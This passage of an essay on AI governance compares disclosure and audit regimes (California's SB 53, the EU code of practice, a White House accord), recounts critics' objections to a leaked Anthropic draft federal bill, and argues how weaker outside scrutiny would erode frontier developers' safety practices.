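| EU code of practice, since 2025 | A framework and model reports, sent to the EU's AI Office and published mainly in summary | Outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
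| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, since September 2026 | Voluntary promises | Outside auditors, whom companies have agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 |

Besides requiring disclosure, SB 53 forbids a large developer to make false or misleading statements about how it follows its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This lets the attorney general enforce a voluntary promise. But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law can punish a company for not doing what it says, but can't stop it from promising less, as Anthropic did when it withdrew the pause commitment. Anthropic also keeps a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, which is the one the law binds most directly.

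The fine is small for companies of this size. Anthropic earned $17 billion in one quarter in the summer of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity and the cost of defending a lawsuit would hurt more than the fine.

California lawmakers chose to leave audits out of the law. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said he was building on a "trust, but verify" approach. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, of how California was putting the law into effect, argues that the state's choices will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

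The EU's code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. Companies send the office their full reports, including material the public can't read. The code lets a company skip outside evaluation if it can show that a model is similar to one already proven safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

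The Accord has the earliest deadline, though a company that ignores it breaks no law. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Each company will also hire its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

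No American state will require an independent audit of a frontier developer until 2028. Amodei wants Congress to go further. Two of the five principles he proposed for federal legislation in November would make testing and auditing compulsory and put embedded evaluators inside every frontier developer. Critics doubted that Anthropic was lobbying for anything so strict.

### The leaked bill

In mid-October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden parts of state AI law, let evaluators work without a licence, and allowed the government to block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

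Critics raised detailed objections to Anthropic's draft bill over a weekend. By 20 October, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, had publicly answered four of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints Cimino's reply and disputes it point by point.

| Objection | Cimino's answer | What Anthropic agreed to change |
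|---|---|---|
| The bill would override too much state law | It should do so narrowly, and only in return for a strong national standard | It would redraft this part, and make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model |
| The government would struggle to block a dangerous model | Courts should guard against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power | Nothing specific |
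| The bill set the threshold for a catastrophe too high | The figures came from Californian law | It was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" |

The draft also lacked the ideas in Amodei's September essay on slowing the industry down. Cimino said they were too new and that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

Mowshowitz objected that the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible. He also pointed out that, under the draft, the government would need evidence from inside a company to persuade a court, but would probably get that evidence only through an evaluator the company had picked.

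In this episode, critics had an effect within days on a very important issue. A federal law overriding state rules could have weakened several of the checks in the table above at once. Anthropic promised to redraft one part of the draft. A month later, Amodei published principles that were stricter than the draft in several ways, though the company had already been working on some of them.

But critics could do nothing until somebody leaked the text, because Anthropic had shown it only to a few congressional offices. Its public statements had called for strong federal standards, and its public conduct was consistent with them. Critics cannot rely on leaks to check a company's lobbying. A promise to redraft is not binding either, so they will have to find out what the next version contains.

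### What weaker scrutiny would do

The likely effects come in stages, and some have already begun.

At first, lapses would go unnoticed for longer. Even under today's scrutiny, Anthropic missed the gap in its weapons classifiers for eleven months and found its fourth break-in only while preparing records for METR. Without an outside reader, it would probably find fewer of its own mistakes, though that is an inference from one case.

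If critics stopped checking, Anthropic might also soften its definitions. It did so even with critics watching, in the security footnote of May 2025 and the public statement about research speed in August 2026. Neither required anyone to lie. A team under pressure can honestly persuade itself that an old definition was too strict, and outside critics are useful mainly because they don't share that pressure. It is conjecture that Anthropic would soften more definitions if nobody objected, but staff who argued against doing so would have less outside criticism to quote.

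Losing even a few critics could lead a company to drop a practice. Suppose five people independently look for a particular lapse, and each has an 8% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 34%. In the earlier example, the leader kept up a practice as long as the chance of exposure was at least 25%. If one critic leaves, the chance is still 28%. If a second leaves, it falls to 22%, and a company that cared only about rewards would drop the practice, even though the second departure would look no different to outsiders from the first.

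Rivals would have less reason to do more than copy Anthropic's announcements. The evidence is strongest on this point because critics have never watched most rivals closely. xAI's framework sets thresholds without tying them to particular safeguards, and OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators fall short of what Altman promised. *Have we already lost* devotes half a sentence to the possibility that xAI had already violated its own policy by early 2026. People can catch rivals too when they pay attention. British lawmakers questioned Google when it was late with a safety report on Gemini 2.5 that it had publicly committed to publishing.

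In the final stage, people would stop believing any company's safety claims, and the race to the top would lose its reward. The November statement is one sign of growing distrust, but nobody has shown that recruits or customers now treat all developers alike.

This last stage, public distrust, may come suddenly. When critics stop checking, they also stop finding problems, so the public might trust AI companies more for a while. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program may have hidden its worst members in this way. After an accident or a leak, the public would distrust careful and careless companies alike, because nobody would have the records to tell them apart. A developer that had kept up its practices would have spent money on them but would be unable to prove that it had followed them.
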